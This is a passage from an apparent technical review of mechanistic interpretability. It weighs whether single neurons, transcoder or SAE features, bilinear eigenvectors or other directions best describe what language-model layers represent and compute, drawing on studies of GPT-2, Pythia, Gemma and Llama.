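A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately without using the same mechanism, a problem that the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits to Olah. Suppose a layer squares a number, and the training data contain only 0, 1 and 2. A transcoder that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ correctly returns 0, 1 and 4, but given 3, it returns 7 instead of 9. Comparing slopes also reveals the difference, without a new input. At $x=2$, the layer's output rises by 4 per unit of input, and the transcoder's by 3.

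*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies a test of this kind to Google's Gemma. It uses the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that shows how much each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. A transcoder with 50 active features can only produce a Jacobian of rank 50 or less, so the paper also calculates the best score that any matrix of that rank could get. Another baseline uses the layer's original neurons, but allows only as many per token as the transcoder has active features. According to the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". To the extent that this is right, researchers have trained a second network to find units that the model already had, and the case for transcoders depends on the features that are not neurons.

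*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) objects instead that transcoders end up "circumventing MLPs entirely". It also questions methods that depend on a dataset, because they may fail on inputs unlike the ones in that dataset.

The transcoder view shares a lot with the other two positions. A transcoder is a sum over units, each with a fixed read vector and write vector. It usually has many more units than the layer has neurons, like the larger, sparser network that Elhage and colleagues suspect real layers simulate. The evidence would favour transcoders over neurons if they closely matched the layer's outputs and slopes on unfamiliar text, using features that mostly do not correspond to neurons. A poor match in the slopes would count against them even if the outputs were right.

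### Bilinear layers

Another approach looks for structure in the weights, without running the model on text. It is easiest in a bilinear layer, which is a gated layer with the SiLU left out:

$$a_i=(g_i\cdot x)(r_i\cdot x)$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, exploit the fact that such a layer only multiplies and adds. Its output along any chosen direction $u$ is

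$$u\cdot\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i (u\cdot w_i)(g_i\cdot x)(r_i\cdot x)=x^{\top}Q_u\,x$$

where the matrix $Q_u$ has one number for each pair of input coordinates. Stacking these matrices for all the output coordinates gives a three-way array, or tensor, that completely describes the layer. The neurons are one way of splitting the tensor into a sum. Eigenvectors are another. One can make $Q_u$ symmetric without changing the output, and then

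$$x^{\top}Q_u\,x=\sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k\cdot x)^2$$

where the eigenvectors $v_k$ are at right angles to each other and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ sets the size and sign of one contribution.

A single neuron that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ has eigenvectors along the two diagonals, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½, because $x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The neuron is the simpler description in this case, but when hundreds of neurons contribute to the same output direction, a few eigenvectors might summarise them all.

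Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this shape in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. After a word such as "not", one output feature turns a push towards negative words into a push towards positive ones. The feature's two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors, and their effects cancelled out, whereas sentiment and negation together strongly activated the positive one. Values computed from those two eigenvectors alone correlated at 0.66 with the output feature's true activation, and at 0.76 when the feature was active. The researchers acknowledge cherry-picking this example, but their wider results are similar. In three language models, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with an active output feature, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75.

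In small image classifiers for handwritten digits, keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors also had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs, which suggests that they reflect the task more than the random initialization.

In deep models, the method needs a set of meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from SAEs. Training an SAE 16 times longer raised the average two-eigenvector correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The approach therefore depends heavily on the dictionaries it might replace. However, it does not yield a fixed set of input directions, since each output direction has its own eigenvectors. Individual neurons also still matter to some extent. Each neuron multiplies its own pair of readings, so rotating the layer's hidden space would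 generally still change the output.

The main limitation is that deployed models are not bilinear. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that a layer with a nonlinear activation function has no equivalent tensor, and that gated layers remain the default. In small models trained on the same amount of data, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical. They also gradually removed the SiLU from TinyLlama 1.1B while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens, which raised its loss by about 0.05. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to match SwiGLU's performance and keep the useful weight structure.

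This view would lose most of its appeal if larger bilinear models needed hundreds of eigenvectors per output, or if the top eigenvectors mixed unrelated properties. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, and that forcing eigenvectors to be at right angles may make them harder to interpret when many of them matter.

### Several components in one neuron

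*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that recovers several components from a single neuron's weight vector in ordinary gated models. Suppose a neuron's gate vector is $0.8p+0.6q$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular directions for unrelated topics. Removing the $p$ component leaves $0.6q$, so the gate no longer responds to the first topic but responds exactly as before to the second. Finding $p$ and $q$ is difficult because any vector can be split in infinitely many ways.

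ROTATE uses the vocabulary as a guide. Multiplying a vector $v$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives one score per token. If $v$ concerns a single topic, a few related tokens should have extreme scores, and the kurtosis of the scores should be high. Other researchers had already linked certain write vectors in Llama 2 7B to single concepts, and the median kurtosis of these vectors was at the 90th percentile for random neurons in the same layers. For each weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a rotated copy $v$ that minimises

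$$L=-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big)+1-\cos(v,w)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ from moving too far from $w$. (The "rotation" is technically a reflection.) The method then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per vector.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each component of these neurons, then wrote some passages that fit the description and some that didn't. A component passed if its neuron was significantly more active on the fitting passages. The paper calls this faithfulness, but it is different from the circuit measure of the same name. In a second test, a language model had to pick the relevant component's description from five candidates.

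| Test | ROTATE | SAE features | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description predicts what activates the neuron | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Judge picks the matching description | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because their training objective was to reconstruct residual stream activations, not to split up weight vectors. In another experiment, removing the component most aligned with a passage pushed the neuron's activation towards zero, while removing a component that aligned with other passages left it almost unchanged. Part of this difference follows from the method, because the researchers assigned each passage to the component with the largest dot product.

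Combining the components' descriptions also gave better descriptions of whole neurons. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred the combined descriptions to Choi and colleagues' 63–69% of the time. This fits Elhage and colleagues' expectation that a mixed neuron's weaker activations have many sources.

ROTATE supports the spread-out view insofar as a typical neuron mixes several properties. But the nonlinearity still acts on the neuron's total input, so its components cannot switch on separately. Running ROTATE on random mixtures of weight vectors from the same layer would be a hard test. If the mixtures produced equally good components, the structure would come from the vocabulary and not from anything special about neurons. ROTATE would also miss a property with no characteristic tokens, because it would not produce high kurtosis.

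### Groups of co-active neurons

Shafran and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for patterns of neurons that are active together. They record a layer's hidden activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a pattern over the neurons, and $Y$ records how much of each pattern every token contains. If two patterns over three neurons are $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,-3)$, a token with one unit of each has activations $(2,2,-3)$, and the second neuron belongs to both patterns. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only $Y$ must be nonnegative. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation would not suit gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. The algorithm alternates between solving for $Z$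 with $Y$ fixed and adjusting $Y$ with $Z$ fixed, until the squared error is small.

These groups are closer to ordinary directions than their name suggests. If we rotate the activations $A$ by $R$, the patterns $RZ$ fit $RA$ exactly as well as $Z$ fit $A$, with the same $Y$. The factorisation therefore doesn't depend on the neuron axes, and guaranteeing small groups requires a limit on how many neurons each pattern can use. If patterns found in the original activations involve only a handful of neurons, and patterns found in rotated activations do not, the neuron basis matters and the groups are what Elhage and colleagues call partially aligned features. If both are equally spread out, the groups are simply directions.

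Avrahamy and colleagues report that Shafran and colleagues' features outperformed SAEs at steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a feature to its activations). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Shafran and colleagues' method as competitive with SAEs on small evaluations but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

### Directions that turn between layers

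*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measures the residual stream and the vectors that attention and feed-forward blocks add to it, not the hidden activations. The axis in the title is the direction the unembedding uses to score the predicted token, not a neuron's axis. The experiments therefore cannot determine whether features align with neurons, but they do provide evidence on whether a feature keeps the same direction throughout a model.

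Oskin trained nine 12-layer models, each with 125 million parameters, that differed only in their random seed. The averages come from the five usable models. Oskin measured the angle between a block's output and the read-out by converting the output into token scores and comparing them with the model's final scores. Attention's output was 75 to 96 degrees away from the read-out at every layer. The feed-forward output stayed near 85 degrees for most of the model, then fell to about 55 degrees at the end.

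Chance would also produce angles near 90 degrees in many dimensions, so an intervention is more informative than the angles alone. Oskin took the vectors that attention averages across tokens and rotated them towards the read-out. A rotation of 10 degrees increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and at 20 degrees the ratio was 84. When each token kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14. Oskin concludes that working in directions away from the read-out stops attention from blurring different tokens' predictions together. Feed-forward layers do not mix tokens, so this cannot directly explain their angle to the read-out. Oskin suggests that they write into the same workspace as attention, which is plausible but still an inference.

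Concept directions in the residual stream turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next, so a direction that exactly matched a concept in one layer would have a cosine of about 0.87 with it in the next. The directions turned mostly as a group. A single rotation predicted their positions in the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they stayed still. Between models trained from different seeds, the concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, even after Oskin aligned the read-outs, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations.

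Oskin could also choose the axes in advance. The models had a fixed rotation inserted halfway through, and an extra training term pushed the first six layers to organise their residual stream around randomly chosen axes. Seven of eight runs trained successfully and organised their residual stream around the chosen axes, with little effect on performance.

These results challenge the idea that a feature has one direction across layers or models, but they are compatible with fixed directions inside a single layer. They also give neurons an advantage, because rotating the residual stream and its neighbouring weights together leaves the hidden activations unchanged. The final prediction also fits the input-output view, because the last few feed-forward layers wrote almost all of it, and a best-fit rotation explained only 38% of the change in the residual stream over those layers. All of these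 results come from one small architecture, and the case against fixed directions would be much weaker if concept directions barely turned in larger models.

### Computation without features

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, doubts that everything a model does decomposes into features. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions from the strong claim that they represent everything this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported. The strong claim matters to researchers who hope to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

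Even a real direction may have no meaning that people can recognise when they look at it alone. A program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Smith also describes SAE features in small Pythia language models that, in one grammatical task, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles. Smith thinks a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it.

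Larger dictionaries may not help. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape, and hide how the model combines colour with shape.

The more radical objection is that some knowledge may have no explicit representation at all. Smith borrows this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, yet may not represent those reasons anywhere, only the choice. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses chess only to show that tacit computation is possible.

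In the comments on the essay, Smith agrees that a mechanism would count against the strong claim if it were hard to express in terms of directions. A reader then asks whether feed-forward layers are already an example. Any such layer can be written as a sum over neurons, which describes it by the directions it reads and writes, so in a literal sense it is not an example. That doesn't show the description is useful, and Smith warns that a vague enough definition of "feature" could let the hypothesis survive any counterexample.

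Smith's doubt applies to meaningful neurons as much as to meaningful directions, but it doesn't refute the claim that the layers compute in neurons. A set of neurons can produce a behaviour even if none of them represents the rule behind it. The best evidence against Smith would be a list of understood features and their interactions that reproduced a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs with almost no error. A dictionary with a sizeable reconstruction error cannot provide this, because the tacit part of the computation might be in what it fails to reconstruct.

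## Whether single neurons carry more meaning than other directions

The representational claim is that single neurons represent single features. For it to hold, neurons must at least carry more meaning than other directions in the same layer. The passages that activate a neuron most usually have something in common, but so do the passages that score highest along many random directions, so finding a common theme in a neuron's top passages is not enough to establish the claim.

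### The rotation baseline

Random directions can look meaningful because the passages that score highest along any direction tend to have similar activation vectors, and therefore similar content. People are also good at finding a theme in 20 short texts once they expect one. Geva and colleagues did not show their students any passages chosen by random mixtures of neurons, so their study does not test whether single neurons carry more meaning than such mixtures.

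The rotation baseline compares single neurons with random directions. A researcher records a layer's activations $a$ on a large body of text, multiplies them all by a random rotation $R$, and runs the same test on the coordinates of $Ra$ as on the neurons. The rotation loses no information and changes only how it is divided into single coordinates. A classifier that weights the neurons by a vector $c$ gives the same output as one that weights the rotated coordinates by $Rc$, because $(Rc)\cdot(Ra)=c\cdot a$. If single neurons do better on the test than single rotated coordinates, the difference must come from the neuron axes.

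Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, each with random background activity of standard deviation 1, and a feature adds 10 to one neuron whenever it is present. A threshold of 5 on that neuron detects the feature almost perfectly. Randomly rotating the activations spreads the feature's effect over all the coordinates, and even the most affected coordinate changes by only about 0.6. If half the examples contain the feature, the best threshold on that coordinate is right about 62% of the time. The best single neuron would also have scored about 62% if the feature had originally lain along a random direction. A large gap in accuracy between the best neuron and the best rotated coordinate is therefore evidence that the feature is aligned with a single neuron, but a best-neuron accuracy somewhat above 50% is not.

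Neurons can outperform rotated coordinates fairly easily, even when they don't each represent a single feature. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests will probably detect each of them much better than a random mixture of 4,096 neurons does, even though it represents two features. A random mixture also adds up so many activations that its values tend to follow a bell curve, whereas some neurons are nearly inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. Any test that gives high scores for rare, strong responses will favour such neurons, even if they respond to several things. Researchers therefore also compare neurons with learned directions, such as the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can outperform neurons that easily outperform random directions.

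### Precedents from vision and BERT

In the first well-known comparison, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) looked at the images that most strongly activated single units of image classifiers, and at those that scored highest along random directions. The random directions seemed just as meaningful as the units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) got the opposite result in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing objects, materials and other concepts, and they counted a unit as a detector only if the regions where it was active closely matched a labelled concept. When they rotated a layer's units, many of the detectors disappeared, although the layer still held the same information. The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement, because matching other people's labels across a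 whole dataset is a much stricter test than having a handful of top images that look related.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in BERT, an older Google language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often had an obvious theme, but the theme could change when the sentences came from a different collection of text. The same happened with mixtures of neurons. One cause is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so it may contain only one of the things a neuron responds to. A convincing test therefore needs varied text, including examples that activate the neuron only moderately and examples that should not activate it at all.

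### Six sets of directions in GPT-2

Kearney compared neurons with other directions on concepts chosen in advance, such as "plural noun" or "this token has appeared before". For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative tokens, controlling for the token itself and its position where possible, and kept half for testing. A direction's score is the accuracy of classifying tokens with a single threshold on its dot product with the residual stream, so guessing would score 0.5. Each set of directions gets the score of its best member.

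The six sets were a layer's read vectors, its write vectors, the coordinate axes of the residual stream, and three sets of singular vectors, which Kearney took from the read weights, the write weights and the recorded residual stream. The singular vectors of a matrix are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. All six sets contain directions in the residual stream, so the experiment tests what the neurons read before the nonlinearity, not their activations. The table shows the results after the attention block of layer 5, just before the feed-forward layer reads the stream.

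| Concept | Read vectors | Write vectors | Coordinate axes | Best set of singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Plural noun | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Past-tense verb | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Adjective | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Part of a noun phrase | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Adverb | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second-to-last token in the sentence | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
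| Third-to-last token in the sentence | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Read vectors did best on nearly every concept, often by a wide margin. All six sets scored fairly low on position in the sentence, perhaps because a model that processes text from left to right can only predict that a sentence is about to end. For the third-to-last token, the read vectors' lead almost vanished. Their lead on repeated tokens also depends on the layer. By layer 9, the best read vector scored only 0.65 and the best coordinate axis 0.61.

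The sets differ in size, which complicates the comparison. The thesis names GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, but its tables list 12, the number in GPT-2 Small. In either model, a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so the read and write vectors had four times as many chances to match a concept. This would matter little if the directions were random. Going from 768 to 3,072 random directions raises the expected best overlap with a feature by about 11%, enough to lift an accuracy of 62% to about 63%. Set size is unlikely to explain a score of 0.94, though it could account for part of the smallest gaps. A proper rotation baseline would use an equal number of random mixtures of the read vectors. The singular vectors of the read weights come closest to that, and on the whole they scored no better than the coordinate axes.

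The success of the write vectors is harder to explain. The symmetry argument gives a reason for features to line up with the nonlinearity's inputs, which depend on the read vectors, but no nonlinearity acts along the write vectors. Kearney's partial explanation is that a neuron's read and write vectors are often nearly parallel or opposite. The write vectors may also do well because each layer's output is a sum of them. Just after the first feed-forward layer added its output, the best write vector detected repeated tokens with 0.92 accuracy, compared with 0.77 for the best read vector. The experiment is therefore better evidence that neurons' vectors are unusually meaningful than that the nonlinearity made them so.

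A high score can also reflect information already in the token embedding rather than something the model computed. The first layer's best read vector identified plural nouns with an accuracy of 0.91 from the token embedding alone.

### How many neurons it takes to detect a feature

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* measures the hidden activations after the nonlinearity. Its sparse probes are classifiers that can use at most $k$ neurons. With $k=1$, a probe tests whether any single neuron detects a given feature. Increasing $k$ shows whether several neurons detect it better together.

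Suppose a neuron is active on all 100 French passages in a dataset, but also on 300 others. Its recall, the share of French passages it is active on, is 1, but its precision, the share of its active passages that are French, is 0.25. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.4. If a second neuron is active on the French passages and a different 300, requiring both to be active leaves only the French ones, and the F1 score rises to 1. If features share neurons, we would expect the score to jump like this when a few neurons are used instead of one. Low precision can also mean that a neuron represents something more general than the feature, such as all Romance languages.

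The choice of negative examples affects which neurons seem to represent a concept. If a researcher looks for a "politician" neuron by comparing politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will pass the test. If the negatives are all names of other people, a neuron for political content will pass instead.

The study covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features, particularly those for specific short phrases, needed combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader contexts, such as French text or Python code. On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, although some features split into finer ones and others showed no clear pattern. This broadly fits the prediction from the toy models that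 common, useful features get their own neurons while rare ones share. But the researchers say they cannot yet firmly conclude whether any neuron has only one meaning, because nobody can test a neuron against every possible feature.

### Neurons that recur across models

If a feature has its own neuron in one model, it might also have one in a second model trained from a different random start. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such pairs among five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens, and averaged these correlations. They then repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models by multiplying the layer by a random matrix, which is approximately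 a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is the first average minus the second. For example, if its best matches average 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among the mixtures, the excess is 0.6.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Those two models are similar in size, so scale alone does not explain the difference. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same control and threshold to follow these neurons through training.

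The recurring neurons usually had clear meanings. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that responded most strongly to the letter on its own and next most strongly to tokens that began with it. Other recurring neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, to medical text, or to places in Canada. The recurring neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. The inputs to the remaining neurons usually followed roughly a bell curve, as one would expect from a random direction.

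Gurnee and colleagues take the result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. It counts against a strong version of the representational claim, in which every training run learns the same features and gives each one its own neuron. It is weaker evidence about how many neurons are meaningful within a single model. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. Two neurons that share a common feature but also represent different rare ones would correlate less well. A neuron could also represent something useful that another training run divided up differently.

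### Neurons against learned features

Random mixtures are a weak baseline, so Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their one-layer model with the features of an SAE trained on the same activations. To avoid judging neurons and features only by their strongest examples, they divided each one's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One researcher rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not guess what it represented, while the median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

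The rater was one of the paper's authors, which is not ideal, but features also scored higher than neurons in automated tests. In one test, the language model Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features. In a second test, Claude used the description to judge whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

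*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar advantage in Pythia-70M, where learned features consistently outscored the baselines, especially in early layers. Scores fell for all methods when the researchers tested descriptions only on random text, without the strongest examples, but the learned features stayed ahead. Both studies used very small models. In a model with 512 neurons, the features of all its training text have to share those neurons, so neurons with one meaning are less likely than in a larger model.

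A learned dictionary also has an advantage that doesn't come from what the model learned, because an SAE can pick up some of the structure of text even from the activations of a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the entries of each of their model's weight matrices and training a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that the trained model's features reflected more than the statistics of the text.

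Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated this kind of check on Pythia models of many sizes, randomising the weights in several ways. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random networks scored similarly on automated interpretability to SAEs trained on the trained networks. This result may be compatible with the earlier check, though it seems to contradict it. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe and its activations are easy to predict, so it can score very well even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and always including a randomised baseline.

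This problem affects some of the 2023 results less than others. Training an SAE on hidden activations does not use the output matrix, so it cannot have fitted the features to the tokens they promote. In a network with random weights, there would be no reason for a feature that responds to Arabic to make Arabic tokens more likely. The 74% against 58% result is therefore better evidence for learned features than a high score for predicting activations. The doubt about automated scores also applies to neurons, and the fairest comparison would subtract the scores obtained in a random network from those of both features and neurons.

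### Comparisons on current models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) repeats the comparison on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with up to 27 billion parameters. Instead of SAEs, it mostly uses transcoders, the wider replacement layers from the previous section. It treats each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. A neuron activates strongly only when its gate value $g_i\cdot x$ is high and $r_i\cdot x$ is large, with either sign. It therefore responds most to inputs along roughly $g_i+r_i$ or $g_i-r_i$, and these two directions can have quite different meanings.

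On 113 classification tasks, covering subjects from sentiment to computer code, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder feature on average in every model. The measure was AUC, the probability that a unit is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one. Two of the paper's tables give different averages, but neurons score higher in both, by 0.01 to 0.07. They did so even though there were fewer of them to choose from. Llama 3.1 8B has 28,672 of these half-neurons per layer, while the larger of its two transcoders has about 131,000 features.

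A second experiment shows that a neuron can have a good AUC for a phrase without being about that phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", against examples that contained only one of the two words in the relevant place. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neurons had average AUCs of 0.85 to 0.89, and the best transcoder features 0.96 to 0.99. The passage that most activated each chosen unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. The phrase was presumably one of many things that slightly changed each neuron's activation, which was enough to separate the examples fairly well.

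The same doubt applies to the 113 tasks and to Kearney's results, since neither shows what else the winning unit responds to. Training a dictionary also doesn't guarantee that it will have the phrase features. On Qwen 3 4B, a plain transcoder passed the top-passage test for only 2.6% of the phrases and a Matryoshka transcoder for 21.7%, although their AUCs were similar.

A third test measures more directly whether a unit has one meaning. A language model is given ten passages for each of two units and must match a further passage to the right unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. This helps reconcile the new results with those of Bricken and colleagues, who sampled the whole range and found neurons very hard to read. It also fits the pattern Elhage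 and colleagues saw in their toy models.

For current models, the answer depends largely on whether weak activations matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token, added a trained linear correction, and found that this preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This suggests that the strong activations account for most of the layer's effect on predictions. However, they trained the correction partly on those predictions, which gave neurons an advantage over transcoders trained to reproduce a layer's output.

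### When learned directions turn out to be neurons

Transcoders offer another test of the neuron axes, because training can choose any direction for their features. The learned features often lie close to single neurons. This would almost never happen if the neuron axes were no better than other directions, because chance overlaps are so small in that many dimensions. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write vectors both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. (The dictionary share is larger partly because the larger model has more neurons and the dictionary stayed the same size.) Neuron features were less common in the early layers of most of the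 models, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had also found the most sharing.

In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron. Training the dictionary had kept the neuron's direction but cut off many of its weaker activations. In these cases the dictionary mostly adds a stricter threshold, so a researcher could get much of the benefit by ignoring a neuron's weak activations.

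Other features combine several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active, each with several meanings. The transcoder features in that layer combined two to four neurons each, and some responded only to red. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* also finds that the same neurons contribute to several features. This looks like the partial alignment that Elhage and colleagues described, in which each feature lies on a few neurons.

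Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that transcoder features unlike any neuron reflect the model at all. They compared the slopes of the transcoder's outputs with those of the original layer (see the previous section). In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two was about 0.3, both for all features together and for neuron features alone. The remaining features alone gave about 0.05. This difference is partly built in, since a feature that copies a neuron's read and write vectors will tend to copy its slopes too. But if the other features combined neurons the way the layer does, they should have scored higher.

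The paper's other main argument is that only neuron features recur reliably when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Its results support this for one training method but not for another. With TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of active features, neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in a dictionary of 32,000 and 48% in a dictionary of a million. With JumpReLU transcoders, where each feature has its own learned threshold, a dictionary of 262,000 had about 67,000 recurring features, of which only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 recurring features therefore matched no neuron, and the researchers do not explain them. Some may reflect regularities in the text, as in Heap and colleagues' random networks, and others may be real features spread across neurons.

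Nearly all of these measurements come from dense models, which run every neuron on every token. Single neurons may do better in mixture-of-experts models. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where each layer has about 90,000 neurons divided among 128 experts, the best single neuron passed the top-passage test for 20.1% of the two-word phrases, compared with less than 1% in the dense models. That is close to the Matryoshka transcoder's result on Qwen 3 4B. Elhage and colleagues had expected experts to reduce the need for features to share neurons, but Gemma 4 also has almost nine times as many neurons per layer as Gemma 3 4B, so the higher rate could come from the experts, the extra neurons, or both.

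## How many neurons a behaviour depends on

The computational claim is that neurons give the shortest faithful description of what a layer does. It may hold even if neurons respond to several things. Researchers test a version of it by counting the units that one behaviour depends on.

### Scoring a circuit

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted earlier data on subject-verb agreement into four sets of sentence openings:

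| Type | Opening | Right and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

Each opening has a partner, such as "The parent", that differs only in whether the noun controlling the verb is singular or plural. The score $m$ is the model's output for the right verb minus its output for the wrong one.

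To test a circuit $C$, researchers use mean ablation. They fix every unit outside the circuit at its average over the dataset and let the circuit's own units respond to the sentence. (Setting units to zero is simpler, but zero may be a value that the rest of the model never normally receives.) Two numbers then describe the circuit:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

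Here $m(M)$ is the average score of the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every unit ablated, and $m(M\setminus C)$ is the score with only the circuit ablated. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and, despite the name, a completeness near 0. In the first section's example, the full model scored "are" 4 points above "is", and ablating every unit reduced the gap to zero. If ablating the circuit alone leaves a gap of 0.8, its completeness is 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour remains without it. This can happen even when faithfulness is 1, such as when the model has a second set of neurons that produces the same behaviour.

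A count made with mean ablation leaves out some of the neurons the behaviour depends on. The sentences in each set share a template, so the averages remove the subject's number but keep whatever the sentences have in common. Neurons that lead the model to predict a verb can therefore stay at their averages without hurting performance, and the circuit needs only the neurons that affect the choice between "is" and "are". The ablation also applies only to the kind of unit being tested. When the units are feed-forward neurons, the attention blocks keep running and can still carry information from the subject to the end of the phrase.

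### Choosing neurons by their gradients

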